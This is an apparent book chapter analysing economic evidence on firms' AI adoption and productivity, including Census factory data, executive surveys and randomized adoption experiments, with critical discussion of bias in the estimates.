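Subtraction leaves a remainder without identifying what it consists of. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) measured one component directly in *Americans Do IT Better*. They wanted to explain why growth in American output per hour rose from 1.3% a year in 1980–1995 to 2.2% in 1995–2006, while in Europe it fell from 2.3% to 1.4%. The difference lay mostly in sectors that used computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale, even though firms on both continents could buy the same computers at similar prices.

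This might be due to conditions in America, such as its large market or light regulation, or to something about American firms. To separate the two, Bloom and colleagues looked at American-owned workplaces in Britain, using official records of more than 11,000 establishments. They left out finance, where the gains might have been illusory. American-owned establishments got more output from their computers than those owned by other multinationals or by British firms, and they also had more computers.

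Bloom and colleagues followed establishments through takeovers to check whether American companies had simply bought the best British sites. The productivity of an establishment's computers rose after an American company took it over, but not after a non-American multinational did. The takeovers were not random, so American buyers could still have been better at spotting sites that were about to improve. But anyone who attributes the result to selection has to explain why only American buyers had this skill and why the improvement showed up in computers.

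A second set of records, for firms in seven European countries, included interviews about management. In the equation that Bloom and colleagues used, the effect of computers on output depends on how the firm is run:

effect of computers = *α* + *σ* × management score

Bloom and colleagues scored how firms promoted, rewarded, hired and fired people. If *σ* is positive, the same computer adds more in a firm with a higher score. American firms scored higher, and this accounted for most of their advantage with computers. Bloom and colleagues claim only that the tougher approach works well with computers, not that it is better in general.

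A British retailer that bought the same system as its American-owned rival, expecting the same returns, would therefore have been disappointed unless it also changed how it promoted and fired people.

### American factories that used AI early

The most detailed evidence of this kind on AI comes from McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions on AI to an official survey of factories, and linked the answers to records of output, staff and equipment at about 28,500 plants in 2021. The survey covered AI that predicts or recognises things, such as software that spots faulty parts in camera images, and came before the language models that spread after 2022. About 23% of American plants used some AI, and most of those used it lightly.

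McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index of AI use, then compared plants whose scores differed by one standard deviation, a typical amount. The result depends heavily on what the comparison holds constant.

| Held constant, each row adding to the one above | Value added at plants with one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|
| Other data-analysis tools | 10% higher |
| Computers and cloud services | 8% higher |
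| Size, industry, energy use, belonging to a larger firm | no clear difference |
| Management practices, skills, type of production | no clear difference |
| Plant age and the stock of machinery | 1.33% lower |

The 10% in the top row comes from a plain comparison. Most of it arises because plants with AI were bigger and in different industries. The last step, which adjusts for machinery, also matters because plants with more AI owned more machinery, and leaving the machinery out attributes the machines' output to AI. The bottom row accounts for both labour and capital, so it shows a loss of total factor productivity.

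A loss of 1.33% may still be too kind to AI if the plants that adopted it were better in ways that the survey missed. McElheran and colleagues therefore used an instrument. The survey asked managers what was holding back AI at their plant, and about 12% named a lack of AI expertise. The calculation for output per worker goes like this:

1. Plants whose managers did not name expertise as an obstacle used slightly more AI, by 0.083 of a standard deviation.
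2. Output per worker at the same plants was about 6% lower, or 0.064 on a logarithmic scale.
3. Assume the answer about expertise has nothing to do with productivity except through AI. Then 0.083 of a standard deviation of AI cost 0.064.
4. A full standard deviation would cost 0.064 ÷ 0.083 = 0.77, which is a fall of about 54%.

Allowing for machinery as well gives a loss of total factor productivity of about 44%.

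That number is the effect of AI on plants that adopted it because expertise did not seem to be a problem, about 3% of the sample, and not on the average factory. The instrument cannot measure the effect on plants that would have adopted AI whatever their manager thought about expertise, because they expected to gain so much that they would have hired the people they lacked. Nor can it measure the effect on plants that would not have adopted AI in any case. The marginal adopters were more likely than average to belong to a larger firm and to sell everything electronically, but much less likely to have digitised their operations or to share a site with headquarters. They therefore had little data to feed the software, and perhaps little help from headquarters.

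The loss disappeared when McElheran and colleagues switched their instrument to a different survey answer, that AI was already in wide use at the plant. That fits the idea that keen adopters fared better.

The method also magnifies small errors, because it scales up a 6% gap between two groups of plants twelvefold. If half of that gap had some other cause, the estimated fall in output per worker would shrink from 54% to 32%. McElheran and colleagues tested for other causes by looking at plants where the answer about expertise made no difference to AI use, such as workshops that make one-off orders. If the answer mattered only through AI, productivity at these plants should not differ with the answer, and they found no significant difference. But the test is too imprecise to rule out a gap of 6%. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* describes an earlier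 version of the study in which the estimated loss was about 60 percentage points.

A separate comparison of about 55,000 manufacturing firms, each measured against itself between 2012 and 2017, gives a loss of about 2%, assuming that almost nobody used AI in 2012. Two methods therefore put the typical loss at 1–2%. A third, much less reliable method puts the loss for hesitant plants at several times that or more. I would trust the direction of the third result but not its size.

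A plant that has still not adopted AI after its neighbours have is more like the plants that only just decided to adopt it than the keen adopters. If those marginal adopters lost heavily, many of the plants that held back in those years were right to, and the average result of earlier adopters would have been a poor guide for them.

### What the older plants lost

The same method gives no clear loss at younger plants and a loss of about 68% at plants at least 25 years old. The records contain signs of real disruption there. Plants that took up AI cut staff, bought more industrial robots and accumulated half-finished goods, as MacroMed did with its first computer-controlled machines. In the J-curve model, the dip appears because the statistics omit investment in new processes, but these factories seem to have lost actual output.

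Part of the reason may be that older plants dropped management habits that had worked. The survey also recorded structured management practices, such as setting production targets that everyone knows and regularly reviewing the figures. Among older plants, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with a fall of 0.83 standard deviations in these practices. The decline was mainly in reviews that included ordinary workers and in workers' awareness of the targets.

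McElheran and colleagues illustrate the value of such habits with an American car plant that Steven Levitt and others studied. Workers there wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to fix the same fault for everyone who did that job. The knowledge collected on these cheap whiteboards is organisational capital, and a plant that hands quality control to a camera may stop collecting it.

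To measure the effect of the lost management practices, the researchers borrowed an estimate from an experiment in Indian factories, where better practices raised productivity. Applied to the American plants, the estimate implies that losing these practices reduced productivity by about 32%, which the researchers describe as roughly half of the total 68% loss.

I think half is too high for the lost practices' share of the loss, because losses of this size multiply. A plant that loses 32% has 68 left out of 100, and to end up at 32 it must then lose 53% of that. The other causes therefore did more damage than the lost practices. On a scale that treats the two alike, the practices account for about 35% of the loss, close to the one third given in the April version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025). The calculation also assumes that the practices are worth as much in Ohio as in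 an Indian mill.

The management practices that suit AI also differ from those that suited computers in Europe. Factories that monitored production closely used more AI, while those that promoted on performance and quickly fired weak workers used less. Tough people management, which helped firms benefit from computers in the 1990s, may not help them benefit from AI.

### The firms that were still there

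In the years after adoption the picture improves. Manufacturing firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. One standard deviation more AI went with 0.8 points more growth in employment, about 0.5 points in sales and 0.3 points in sales per worker. Younger firms did best. The results for different ages can be worked out from the published estimates:

| Age of firm | Value added by 2017, with one standard deviation more AI | Extra growth in sales per worker, 2017–2021 |
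|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3% higher | 1.1 points |
| 25 years | 2% lower | 0.3 points |
| 50 years | 4% lower | none |

On these figures, the J-curve is an average of young firms, which had no dip, and old firms, which had a dip and hardly recovered. Even the average recovery was small. By 2017, firms with more AI had 2.6% lower sales, after adjusting for staff and equipment, and by 2021 they had made up less than a fifth of that. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the second is not adjusted for equipment, but at that pace the typical adopter would have needed roughly another two decades to get back to where it started. The recovery may have sped up since. McElheran and colleagues cannot say when the gains overtook the losses, because their data stop too early.

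These growth figures also leave out firms that closed, and that makes them too high.

Suppose 100 firms adopt a technology, and half gain 20% while half lose 20%, so the expected gain is zero. Half of the losers then close. A researcher who comes back four years later finds 75 firms, 50 of them up by 20% and 25 down by 20%, for an average gain of 6.7%. The accounts are accurate, but a firm deciding whether to buy the technology still has an expected gain of zero, because it does not know whether it will be among the 75.

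Closures among firms that did not adopt cause the same bias, so comparing surviving adopters with surviving non-adopters removes some of it, but it removes all of it only if adopting has no effect on the chance of closing. A technology that widens the range of results, as AI apparently did here, pushes more firms to the bottom as well as to the top. McElheran and colleagues warn that their growth estimates are probably biased upward and that the long-run effects could be less favorable. The estimated initial dip may also be too small, because the comparison with 2012 uses only firms that still existed in 2017. A firm that adopted AI in 2014 and closed in 2016 is missing from both halves of the J.

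### Profits at the largest companies

Yu and colleagues scored the annual reports of large listed companies from 2016 to 2025 for signs of AI, and compared each company's profit margin with its own record in other years. Margins were one to three percentage points lower in the early stages of adoption and about six points higher when AI was deeply integrated into the business. The average margin in the sample was about 12%, so six points is an increase of about half.

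The dip and the large rise both occurred at companies outside the technology sector. Their margins were two to three points lower while they explored and piloted AI, and nearly 13 points higher once AI was at the core of the business. Technology companies had no dip and gained about five points. Yu and colleagues count only 19 companies outside technology in the most advanced group, so one or two can change the result. In the same group, two companies whose shares fell for unrelated reasons, one in dental products and one in payroll software, accounted for nearly half of an apparent 23% drop in valuation.

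The scoring method causes a subtler problem. A company gets the top score if its annual report presents AI as central to both its strategy and its financial performance. The next score down requires explicit expectations of savings or revenue. Companies seldom write that AI is central to their financial performance in a bad year. Some of the link between top scores and high profits therefore exists because profitable companies are more likely to write reports that earn the top score.

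The sample is also subject to survivorship bias. It holds 510 companies over ten years, although the index has about 500 members at any one time and replaces some every year. Airbnb joined in 2023, yet the data include its earlier years. A company that invested in AI in 2018 and then shrank is less likely to be in the sample than one that invested and grew.

Profits rose, but Yu and colleagues report no meaningful gain in sales per employee at any level of adoption. For companies that were exploring or piloting AI, they estimate that sales per employee were 3–5% lower. They suggest that outside the technology sector the causation may be reversed, with lower sales per employee making AI more attractive to companies. If the higher margins are real, they came from lower costs per dollar of sales, which a company can achieve in many ways without AI.

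Other studies of listed companies have found better results. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites work by Tania Babina and others, who found that American listed companies that invested actively in AI grew faster in sales and market value and released more new products. Listed companies are larger and better financed than most of the plants in the Census data, and they had to succeed before they could list, so both sets of results can be correct for the firms they cover.

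Which listed firms gain seems to depend partly on things outside their control. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, studied Chinese listed firms from 2016 to 2022 and used patents to measure how far each technical field had already combined with AI. Firms with strong AI skills were more productive if their field was ready, and gained little if it was not. In drug discovery, for example, early attempts to use AI often failed because biological data were scattered or inaccessible, and later ones succeeded after academics and others had built large databases. Firms' gains came much more from progress in their field than from their own changes of direction. This is a good reason to wait, since a drug company in 2012 could not have built the missing databases alone.

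Firms that wait can also hire people who have learned elsewhere. Wang and colleagues traced AI workers through 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 and found that companies gained productivity from the AI investments of the firms they hired from. After adjusting for the number of people, the gains were two to three times those from hiring ordinary computing staff. They came almost entirely from hiring from firms that had few layers of management and experimented constantly. Selection is a concern here too, because good firms attract good recruits. Wang and colleagues try to address it by using differences in how strictly states enforce noncompete agreements.

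Records that follow workers do not depend on how a company describes itself. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, taken in late 2023 and 2024, to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. But the tools of 2024 were assistants that workers consulted, and by late 2026 firms were using agents that carry out whole tasks. The Danish result is good evidence that a tool can be widely used for two years without changing pay or hours, but it is weak evidence about agents.

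### Gains at rivals' expense

All these comparisons use non-adopting firms to estimate what would have happened to the adopters if they had not adopted. That estimate is wrong if the adopters took customers from the non-adopting firms.

Two firms might each sell $100 million a year until one automates, cuts its prices and takes $10 million in sales from the other, leaving them at $110 million and $90 million. A researcher who reports the $20 million gap as the effect of automation overstates the adopter's gain, which was $10 million, and misses that the industry's total sales did not change.

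*Competing with Robots* (Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturing firms. Only 598 of them adopted industrial robots between 2010 and 2015, but they employed about a fifth of the country's manufacturing workers. Adopters became more productive and hired more people, while their competitors shrank and total employment in the affected industries fell. Data on the adopters alone would therefore have suggested that robots create jobs.

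This is market selection much as Alchian described it, and it began with firms that were already large. It is also an example of the redistribution that Brynjolfsson listed among the possible reasons for the productivity paradox.

The lost customers still matter to an owner deciding whether to buy. In the example, if both firms automate, each keeps its $100 million in sales. The second firm then sells $10 million more than it would have without automating, even though the industry sells no more than it did before either firm bought a robot.

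## What firms say about their use of AI

Company accounts show what a firm earned but seldom why it bought or rejected a technology, so researchers have to ask managers. The answers are hard to compare, even on how many firms use AI. Recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

### Why adoption rates differ

Estimates of AI use differ partly because use has grown quickly and the surveys were taken at different times. But two surveys of American firms in the last two months of 2025 found rates of 18% and 78%. The lower rate is from the Census Bureau, which collects answers from about 20,000 firms every two weeks. The higher rate is from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which surveys about 1,000 senior executives a month.

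Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, thinks the two surveys differ mainly because they weight firms differently. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, while the Atlanta Fed weights firms by their number of employees, so its 78% is roughly the share of American workers whose employer uses AI. Nearly all firms are small, but most people work for large ones, and large firms use AI more. The table combines Allen's figures on firm size with Census rates up to October 2026, which Willison (2026) charts in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The 20% for the smallest firms is a rough assumption.

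| Employees | Share of firms | Share of workers | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 27% | 20% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 8% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 10% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56% | 40.7% |

The average rate of AI use is about 21% when counted by firms and about 34% when counted by workers. TechInformed also reports a rate of about 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

That is a big difference, but the result is still far below 78%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, applied the same weighting to the actual answers from the winter of 2025–26, which raised the figure from 18% to 32%. Weighting accounts for about 14 points of a 60-point gap. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in the questions and in who answers them, which Allen treats as secondary.

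The Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. The Atlanta Fed shows executives a list that includes text generation, visual content, data processing with machine learning, and robotics, and asks which their business currently uses. A manager who had a chatbot draft a letter last month can tick "text generation" on the list and truthfully answer no to the Census Bureau. Allen adds that Census respondents may still take the question to mean substantial use, because the Bureau originally worded it to capture that.

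Survey results also depend on who answers. About a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Executives should know more, but Allen suspects they may also feel pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency. A few years ago there was pressure not to report it, because companies worried about what staff were pasting into chatbots.

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several differing counts of AI use by firms. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, but 36% of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp, which handles payments for businesses, found that 55.9% of its American customers paid for an AI product in September 2026. This measure doesn't depend on what people remember or want to admit,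 but it misses free tools and covers only firms that chose to use Ramp.

None of these is the true rate, and the most useful one for the invoice office would be the rate among similar offices. Surveys measure change more reliably, as long as the question stays the same. The Bank of England asked British firms the same question twice, and the share using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% at the end of the year. The American series already has a break in November 2025, when the Census Bureau widened its question. It may get another, because an executive order in September 2026 required federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, and a baker who uses AI for bookkeeping might well say no when asked about super intelligence.

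### Six thousand executives

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The Atlanta Fed's survey supplied the American data. Most of the firms belonged to panels run by central banks. The American and British teams recruit by telephone, check respondents' identities and don't pay them. These precautions matter because impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of people like chief executives.

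On average, 69% of firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The most common use was generating text, at 41% of firms. The firms' executives used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week, and 28% did not use it at all.

When asked about the past three years, 89% of firms said AI had not affected their sales per employee, and more than 90% said it had not affected their number of employees. Some of these firms did not use AI, but if 69% did and only 11% noticed any effect on productivity, then at least 58% used it and noticed no such effect, or about five in six users.

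The Census Bureau got a similar answer about jobs. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 95.7% of firms saw no change in employment from AI over six months, while 2.3% saw an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The figures were nearly the same two years earlier.

The executives expect AI to do more for productivity over the next three years, raising it by 1.4% on average. Yotzov and colleagues estimated that average from a survey question that offered ranges, counting a gain below 5% as 2.5% and anything larger as 7.5%. Of the firms, 60% expected no effect, a quarter expected a small gain, 12% expected a large one, and a few expected losses. The small gains add about 0.6 points to the average and the large ones about 0.9. So the 1.4% describes few firms, and more than half of it comes from the 12% of executives who expect a large gain. If those executives had in mind a gain of 15%,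 the average would be about 2.3%.

Yotzov and colleagues show that the executives on these panels predict their own sales and staff numbers a year ahead quite well, which is good evidence that they know their firms. But the AI forecast is harder, because it looks three years ahead and executives must work out how much of a change in sales is due to AI. The British forecasts also changed a good deal within 2025, with the expected productivity gain rising from 1.5% to 1.9% and the expected cut in jobs from 0.8% to 1.4%. American executives expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2%, while American employees expect it to increase employment by 0.5%.

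Firms have been more accurate about their short-term adoption of AI. TechInformed describes a July 2026 paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared what firms told the Census Bureau they would do with what they reported six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

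### What they spend, and what they think they get

Most surveys of AI adoption leave out cost, which financial executives can report. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 of these executives around the end of 2025, mostly chief financial officers of American companies. The median small firm (fewer than 500 employees) planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026. The median large firm planned to spend $300,000, and about 30% of large firms planned to spend more than $1 million. Small firms planned to spend more per employee, $357 compared with $258 at large firms.

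Subscriptions, services and training take up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at large ones. The rest covers things like hardware and in-house software. A subscription is easy to cancel, so a firm that is unsure about AI loses little of its option to wait by taking one out. Half of the executives said AI would not replace any roles at their firm, 6% were unsure, and 44% described at least some replacement. Much of their AI spending therefore goes to helping workers rather than replacing them.

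Baslandze and colleagues measured productivity in two ways from the same questionnaire. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker, which gives the perceived gain. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and how much it had changed employment. Subtracting one from the other gives the gain that those answers imply:

implied gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

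If AI raises revenue by 2% and cuts staff by 1%, revenue per worker rises by about 3%. These are the average answers:

| Change due to AI | Small firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2025 | Small firms, 2026 (expected) | Large firms, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.54% | 1.04% | 1.82% | 1.83% |
| Employment | −0.01% | −0.01% | 0.08% | −0.70% |
| Implied gain | 0.55% | 1.05% | 1.74% | 2.53% |
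| Perceived gain | 1.67% | 2.10% | 2.97% | 3.06% |

The implied gains here come from subtracting the averages, so they differ slightly from the ones Baslandze and colleagues calculate firm by firm. In every column, executives perceive a larger gain than their answers about revenue and staff imply. In 2025 the perceived gain was three times the implied gain at small firms and twice the implied gain at large ones.

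Such a gap could arise in the invoice office without anybody lying. Suppose an AI tool lets the clerks finish the day's invoices half an hour early. The manager sees faster work and reports that output per worker has risen. But the office still processes the same number of invoices at the same price with the same 20 people, so revenue per worker has not changed.

Baslandze and colleagues interpret the gap as a delay in which tasks get quicker first and revenue follows once firms have learned to use the time, much like the productivity J-curve. They note that the gains executives perceived for 2025 are close to the implied gains for 2026. But the 2026 figures are the same executives' forecasts, so the match shows that executives believe in a delay, not that the revenue will arrive.

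Executives may also be too optimistic. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them slower, and they were judging only their own work, which is easier to judge than a whole company's. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that management's optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity. Layoffs that companies connected with AI were linked to productivity, but cutting staff raises sales per worker for a while whether or not a machine has taken over the work.

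The gap also helps to explain why two nearly simultaneous surveys produced such different results. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, which is close to the implied measure, and found a gain of about 0.3% over three years. A newspaper could report from the CFOs' answers that AI had raised output per worker by about 2% in a single year. Anyone comparing such surveys needs to know whether the questions were about work or sales.

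### The reasons firms give for holding back

Baslandze and colleagues asked the firms that had not invested in AI in 2025 why not. Small and large firms gave much the same reasons: the technology was immature or its abilities uncertain, their staff lacked training, and they worried about privacy. Firms that doubt the technology have a reason to wait for something better, while training staff is an expense that a supplier's quote leaves out. Price was not among the top reasons, which makes sense for a product that firms can rent for a few hundred dollars per worker.

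Companies that have already bought AI give another reason for not going further. Peck (2026), in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*, reports that banks are holding off on big changes because they fear hacks, or fear having to pay when an AI agent buys something a customer didn't want. An estimate based on hours saved might show an excellent return for such a bank, but it would leave out the small risk of a very large loss.

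In many surveys, the most common reason firms give for not using AI is that it has nothing to do with their business. Friesen (2026) reports in *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* that 52.7% of Canadian businesses had no plans to use AI when Statistics Canada last asked. In a 2023 British survey, half of the firms answered that AI was "not applicable".

Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, used that British survey to examine whether how well a firm is run helps explain its use of AI, a reason managers are unlikely to volunteer. In 2020 and 2023, the Office for National Statistics asked firms with at least ten employees 23 questions about management, such as how often they reviewed performance figures and whether staff knew their targets, and turned the answers into a score between 0 and 1. The 2023 survey also asked about technology. That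 gave Coyle and colleagues 7,525 firms with a management score from before the spread of chatbots and a record of AI use after it.

A firm with a management score 0.1 higher in 2020 was about 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to use AI three years later, after allowing for size, industry, age, region and productivity. The comparison was between firms that used AI and firms that said it applied to them but had neither tested nor used it. About a third of these firms used AI, so the effect is modest.

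Management scores were more closely related to firms' use of AI than to their use of other technologies. The relation with cloud computing was less than half as strong as with AI, and there was no clear relation with robots, specialised software or specialised equipment. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses*, accept that the technologies are at different stages. AI was new in 2023, while 70% of firms already had specialised software and 75% used the cloud. Well-run firms might be early to adopt anything new, but rarity alone does not explain the result, because robots were as rare as AI (8.5% of firms against 8.6%) and good management did not predict their use.

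Tracking performance figures and setting clear targets mattered most. Poquiz and Nguyen suggest that firms that do this already have the data AI needs, or that targets help departments coordinate a change that affects all of them. McElheran and colleagues similarly found that American factories that monitored production closely used more AI.

Coyle and colleagues left out the firms that answered "not applicable", which may hide part of the effect. AI surely doesn't apply to some of these firms, but a manager who keeps no figures on how long tasks take will also find it hard to notice that a program could do them faster. If poor management leads firms to say that AI doesn't apply to them, the comparison omits some of the clearest cases.

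Something else, such as an ambitious owner, may lead a firm both to set careful targets, which raise its management score, and to use AI. Measuring management three years earlier rules out AI as the cause of the good management, but such an owner could still explain both.

Managers who turn software down may not know what would have changed their decision. AT&T's staff blamed a shortage of young women for the move to automatic switching, but records from hundreds of cities did not support this explanation. Similarly, the Bureau of Economic Analysis found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what happened later in their industries. A firm that says its staff lack training might adopt AI if they were trained, or its managers might then realize that they were worried about privacy. One way to find out is to run survey experiments, which give randomly chosen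 managers new information and record whether their plans change.

### What "no effect" means

Although 89% of executives report that AI has had no effect on productivity, it may still be worth its cost at many firms, with gains too small for executives to notice. Suppose a company spends $357 a year on AI for an employee who earns $50,000, and the employee saves half an hour in each 40-hour week. That time is worth $625 a year, more than the tool costs. But sales per employee can rise by 1.25% at most, and only if the firm turns every saved minute into something it can sell. Sales change by more than that in an ordinary year for reasons unrelated to AI, so an executive answering honestly would report no effect.

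By contrast, the software company that doubled its developers' output was spending $856 per developer a month on its main AI tool by April 2026, nearly thirty times the typical small firm's budget per employee. Elsewhere, shallow use is still the norm. In an International Finance Corporation survey of 1,666 firms in emerging markets, 71% used AI, but most of those firms were still experimenting or making limited use of it (Nordqvist 2026, *Most emerging-market firms in an IFC survey use AI*). In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents at large organisations said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*).

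The most common uses of AI may also not be the ones that raise productivity most. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, finds that European labour productivity was higher where more firms used AI between 2021 and 2025, and that the link was strongest for image recognition and process automation. In the survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, twice as many firms used AI to generate text as to process images. The European result is only a correlation, and more productive firms are more likely to adopt AI, as the British executives' accounts confirm.

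Shallow use can explain the missing effect, but some firms may use AI only lightly because they tried it and got little from it. If they kept a few cheap subscriptions, they would look exactly like firms that were just starting. In the British data for 2023, slightly more firms had tested AI without using it (9.2%) than were using it in their work (8.6%). Some of the firms that had only tested it were probably still doing so, and the tools have improved enormously since, but others had presumably decided against using it.

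Spending more on AI doesn't guarantee that a firm will know what it gained. Peck describes a personnel executive who inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. Peck also cites the economist Torsten Slok, who finds that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at large American companies outside the biggest technology firms. Slok's averages are too broad to show that AI has failed, because they combine the few companies that use it heavily with the many that hardly use it.

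Asking the same firms again would help distinguish between these explanations. If the firms that reported no effect in 2025 have since moved AI into their main operations, they were probably starting small. If they have let their subscriptions lapse, their answer can probably be taken literally. Several of the panels behind *Firm Data on AI* survey the same executives repeatedly, and the June 2026 slides by Yotzov and colleagues set out a plan to repeat the questions every six months. The second round, planned for May to July 2026, would add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea.

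## Experiments on what makes firms adopt

Managers' explanations for holding back are partly guesses, so researchers have removed possible obstacles at randomly chosen firms to see whether more of those firms then adopt. If the invoice office is holding back because its owner doubts the supplier's figures, reliable figures would help. If the reason is that its clerks stand to lose, a bonus for them would help, and if nobody there can see which steps of the work the software suits, examples from similar offices would.

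Economists have tested all three kinds of remedy across six experiments. The results are hard to interpret because a treatment often changes two things at once, and some teams recorded what firms planned instead of what they did.

### Profit that owners had passed up

Two of the experiments tested whether firms pass up profit even when someone gives them a better method. Neither involved computing.

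In *Does Management Matter*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) studied large textile firms in India. They gave free consulting on management practices to randomly chosen plants and compared them with plants that got none. The practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year by improving quality and efficiency and reducing inventory. Within three years they had also led to the opening of more plants. Bloom and his co-authors concluded that a lack of information had been the main obstacle to adoption, because the owners had not known about the practices or had not believed they would be profitable.

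Bloom and colleagues think competition had not already taken these owners' customers by the time the consultants arrived because managers' time was scarce, which kept the better firms from expanding. If an owner can supervise only two mills, a well-run firm stays at two mills however high its margins, and its badly run rivals keep their customers. In the earlier example of market selection, an efficient firm needed 29 years to reach half the market even though it could expand whenever it had the money.

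The sample had only 17 firms, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary from the research charity Innovations for Poverty Action. Suppose productivity growth varies by about 15 percentage points from firm to firm by luck alone. If the 17 firms were split into groups of eight and nine, the gap between the two averages would vary by about 7 points by chance. A measured gain of 17% could then come from a true gain anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

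The finding about information is also less direct than the finding about productivity. Consultants who work in a plant help make the changes as well as giving advice, and an owner who had read the same advice in a leaflet might have done nothing. And because the firms paid nothing for the advice, the 17% gain leaves out its cost, much as the invoice office's 100% return leaves out the cost of redesigning its work.

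*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. The researchers invented a die, a tool for cutting out the panels of a football, that wastes less of the main raw material, and gave it to a random group of producers. Nearly all of them stood to gain, yet after 15 months few were using it. Ignorance of the new method therefore cannot fully explain why so few adopted it.

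Atkin and colleagues suspected that the way the firms paid their workers was holding back adoption. Cutters and printers are typically paid by the piece, so they gain nothing when the firm saves material. The new die slowed them down, at least at first, so they stood to lose pay, as the invoice clerks would if they were paid by the piece. Some told the owners that the die was no good.

The researchers ran a second experiment among the firms that already had the die. They offered one cutter and one printer per firm a single payment of about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the die. The payment was small for the firm, and adoption rose significantly. Giving firms the die for free had not been enough, so this result is what we would expect if a conflict inside the firm caused the delay.

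However, the bonus both paid the workers for their trouble and let the owner watch somebody use the die properly. An owner who had heard only complaints may have adopted the die because of the demonstration. Either way, the obstacle was inside the firm. If the demonstration led to adoption, an owner could hire an outside cutter for a day, but if the money did, the owner has to change how the firm pays people.

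The bonus cost little, but the owners had not offered one themselves, perhaps because the workers' reports had misled them. An owner who believes that a tool is useless has no reason to pay anyone to learn it, so the reports helped preserve the pay scheme that had led workers to make them.

Atkin and colleagues also found that neither firm size, the ability of workers or managers, nor the quality of a firm's footballs explained which firms adopted. Size predicted adoption very well for telephone exchanges and mechanical reapers. The difference may be that the researchers gave the die away, so larger firms had no purchase cost to spread over more output. But so few firms adopted that the check could easily have missed a real difference between adopters and other firms.

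### Telling firms what their rivals do

AI, unlike the cutting die, is already known to most managers. But they may not know how much it has saved other firms or how many of their rivals use it. In two experiments, researchers gave managers this information.

Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, added questions to the 2025 wave of INVIND, a long-running Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,000 firms took part.

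1. Each firm estimated what share of its competitors already used advanced technologies, meaning AI or robots.
2. Half the firms, chosen at random, then learned the actual share among firms of their size in their sector.
3. All the firms predicted the share for 2027 and stated their own plans.

The firms' first estimates were too low by 24.6 percentage points on average. Those that learned the true figure were 6.7 points more likely to plan to adopt robots, a rise from about 38% to 44%. The effect was concentrated among the firms that had underestimated their rivals most. Plans for AI did not change significantly, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

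Cullen and colleagues estimate that when a firm expects the share of its competitors adopting robots to be one percentage point higher, its own chance of planning to adopt them rises by 0.704 percentage points. Taken literally, this means that a subsidy that directly persuaded 1% of the firms in a sector to adopt would lead another 0.7% to follow, then another 0.5%, and so on, until about 3.4% had adopted. But this depends on firms noticing one another's robots, and the firms in the study had badly underestimated how many their rivals had.

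A firm may follow its rivals in adopting a technology to avoid falling behind, or because it takes their purchases as a sign that the technology works. A monopolist has nobody to fall behind, so if firms mainly wanted to keep up, the information should have had the largest effect in markets with many competitors. The effect was instead somewhat larger in concentrated markets and at firms that charged well above their costs. It was also larger at firms with a small market share, which is more consistent with wanting to keep up. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they cannot show which motive is stronger. But the information still had an effect where competition was weak, which suggests that firms were at least partly learning from each other.

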